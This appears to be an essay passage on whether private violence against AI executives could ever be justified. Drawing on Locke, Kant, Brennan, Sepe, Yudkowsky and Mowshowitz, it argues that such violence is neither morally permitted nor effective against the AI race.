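The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims the *monopoly of legitimate physical force* in its territory. On this view, private people may use force only where the law allows it, such as in self-defense. The law could be mistaken about what morality permits, so the monopoly itself needs a moral justification.

In his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that without a government, everyone would have the right to enforce the moral law against wrongdoers. But people favor themselves and their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly, so they do better to give this power to an impartial judge. He kept an exception for emergencies. A traveler may kill a robber who attacks him for his coat, because the law can't arrive in time, but he must go to court against a thief who has already stolen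 everything he owns.

An AI director isn't much like either criminal, since he hasn't yet done the harm and isn't about to do it within minutes. There is time to ask a judge or a legislature to stop him, and for Locke that is decisive. Locke also allowed people to resist a government that betrayed their trust, but he expected this to follow a long series of abuses that the people in general could recognize. He didn't give each citizen the right to declare that the government had failed and then attack another private person.

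Immanuel Kant argued in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that even well-meaning people disagree about what justice requires, and that nobody's rights are secure if each person enforces his own opinion. One person's judgment, however wise, has no authority over anyone else, so only a public authority acting for everybody may settle such disputes by force. Kant allowed people to fight off an immediate attack, but on his view, someone who appoints himself to enforce the public's rights against A wrongs the directors even if he is right about the risk.

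Mowshowitz reports in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that some supporters of AI have called for violence against its opponents, arguing that AI could cure diseases, so anyone who delays it is a murderer. If sincere alarm entitled one person to attack a developer, it would entitle another to attack the people trying to slow the developer down. Both would be permitted to act on the belief that they were saving lives, even though they can't both be right.

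Yudkowsky addresses this problem by distinguishing lawful force from private force. He accepts that laws rest on the threat of violence and that some laws are terrible. But people can learn what the law requires and avoid its force by obeying, as they avoid jail by paying their taxes. He wants Altman, like everyone else, to face only this kind of force. No decision could keep Altman safe from private force, because one frightened stranger might attack him for continuing and another for stopping.

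A commenter replied that states can be unpredictable too, and that Parliament had the better claim to be upholding the law when it fought Charles I. This is a good objection to the idea that only an existing government can use force legitimately. But it doesn't help a lone attacker much, because Parliament was a representative body that appealed to public rules, while he has only his own opinion.

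The farmer in Bolivia raises a different difficulty, because he can't vote in American elections and has never handed his rights to the American government. Kant would answer that countries should create a common legal order, and Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would be a step toward one. Until then, the farmer's own government can negotiate for him, which is likely to protect him better than violence would.

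### Brennan's challenge to official immunity

The philosopher Jason Brennan rejects much of the case for leaving force to the state. In Reason's *When Nonviolence Isn't Enough*, he describes a 2017 traffic stop in Euclid, Ohio, where police pulled a driver over for a minor violation. One officer kept hitting the driver after police had pinned him to the ground. Brennan argues that an armed witness could have been justified in shooting the officers. His *moral parity thesis* holds that people have the same right of self-defense against government officials as against anyone else. He applies it "even and perhaps especially in reasonably just democratic regimes".

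AI executives aren't officials, so they never had the special immunity that Brennan rejects. That doesn't make violence against them easier to justify, because parity only means that the ordinary conditions for self-defense apply to everybody. According to Reason, a defender must reasonably believe that force is necessary to prevent an imminent, severe injury, and may not use violence if a peaceful method would work just as well.

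Brennan also thinks violence can be a good way to stop immediate violence but is rarely a good way to fix a systemic problem. A witness who shoots the officer is trying to save the driver, not to reform the police, and the shooting could end the beating. The AI race is a systemic problem, since each company keeps going partly because the others do. Attacking one executive would leave the other companies and their computers untouched.

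Some of his other arguments might seem to help an attacker. In reply to people who worry about vigilantes, he says that a passer-by may step in if the police ignore a mugging, and someone could say that the government is ignoring the racers in the same way. But the passer-by may step in only to stop the mugging, not to burn down the mugger's house in the hope of deterring other muggers.

Brennan also thinks that most people are too obedient to authority, not too ready to fight it. This is plausible for soldiers who receive unjust orders, but it is less reassuring about assassination, because a few people with bad judgment can do enormous harm even if almost everyone else is timid. He adds that armed self-defense helped protect the American civil rights movement. If so, this is evidence that violence can protect people from violent attackers, but it does not show that violence can slow down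 an industry.

In *When All Else Fails*, a review of Brennan's book of the same name, Sepe objects that Brennan underestimates the need for coordination. Sepe imagines a civilian who attacks an officer to protect a suspect, while another civilian attacks the first to protect the officer. Without a shared rule about whose judgment counts, people with good intentions can kill each other. Sepe borrows from Joseph Raz the idea that an authority is legitimate when people act better by following its directions than by relying on their own judgment. Governments don't always pass that test, but they pass it more easily when the question is how much risk an AI company adds than when a man is being beaten in plain view. A person could therefore accept everything Brennan says about the beating and still leave AI companies to the courts and Congress.

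### Does belief in the danger imply support for violence?

Some critics say that people who predict human extinction but condemn violence must be cowards or liars. Mowshowitz quotes one who asks why an activist doesn't attack a data center if stopping AI is so important. These critics assume that violence would reduce the danger, which Yudkowsky denies. By analogy, he asks how sure a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before killing puppies, which wouldn't cure the cancer however sure the parent was.

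A reader of the essay found this comparison unfair, since Altman does contribute to the race and puppies don't contribute to cancer, and suggested imagining a parent who kills smokers instead. That comparison is better because smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers still wouldn't cure the child. Yudkowsky's own historical example is stronger. In 1945, many people thought nuclear weapons would eventually destroy their cities if every country got them. Those who acted on the fear worked for controls on the weapons, which had a better chance of helping, and didn't attack the owners of uranium mines to prove their sincerity.

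The critics sometimes add that anyone who calls violence ineffective would support it if it worked. Mowshowitz replies that people talk about effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral. He thinks it would be wrong even if it were effective, and he makes an exception only for the state enforcing its laws. This seems right as a rule for a political movement, since frightened people are bad at judging when they have found an exception, but it is harder to defend as a claim about every possible case, because it would forbid shooting the officer in Euclid. Still, a person can think that violence might be justified in some extreme emergency without thinking that the AI race is one.

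Other critics blame the warnings. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about these groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalize anxious young people even if nobody calls for violence. That risk is a reason to choose words carefully, and Mowshowitz urges activists to stop calling developers murderers. But it isn't evidence that the warnings are false, and keeping quiet about a real danger would leave the public unable to deal with it peacefully. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody to urge restraint. Organized groups can't always restrain people, though. Stop AI says that the man accused of attacking Altman's home once joined its online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there.
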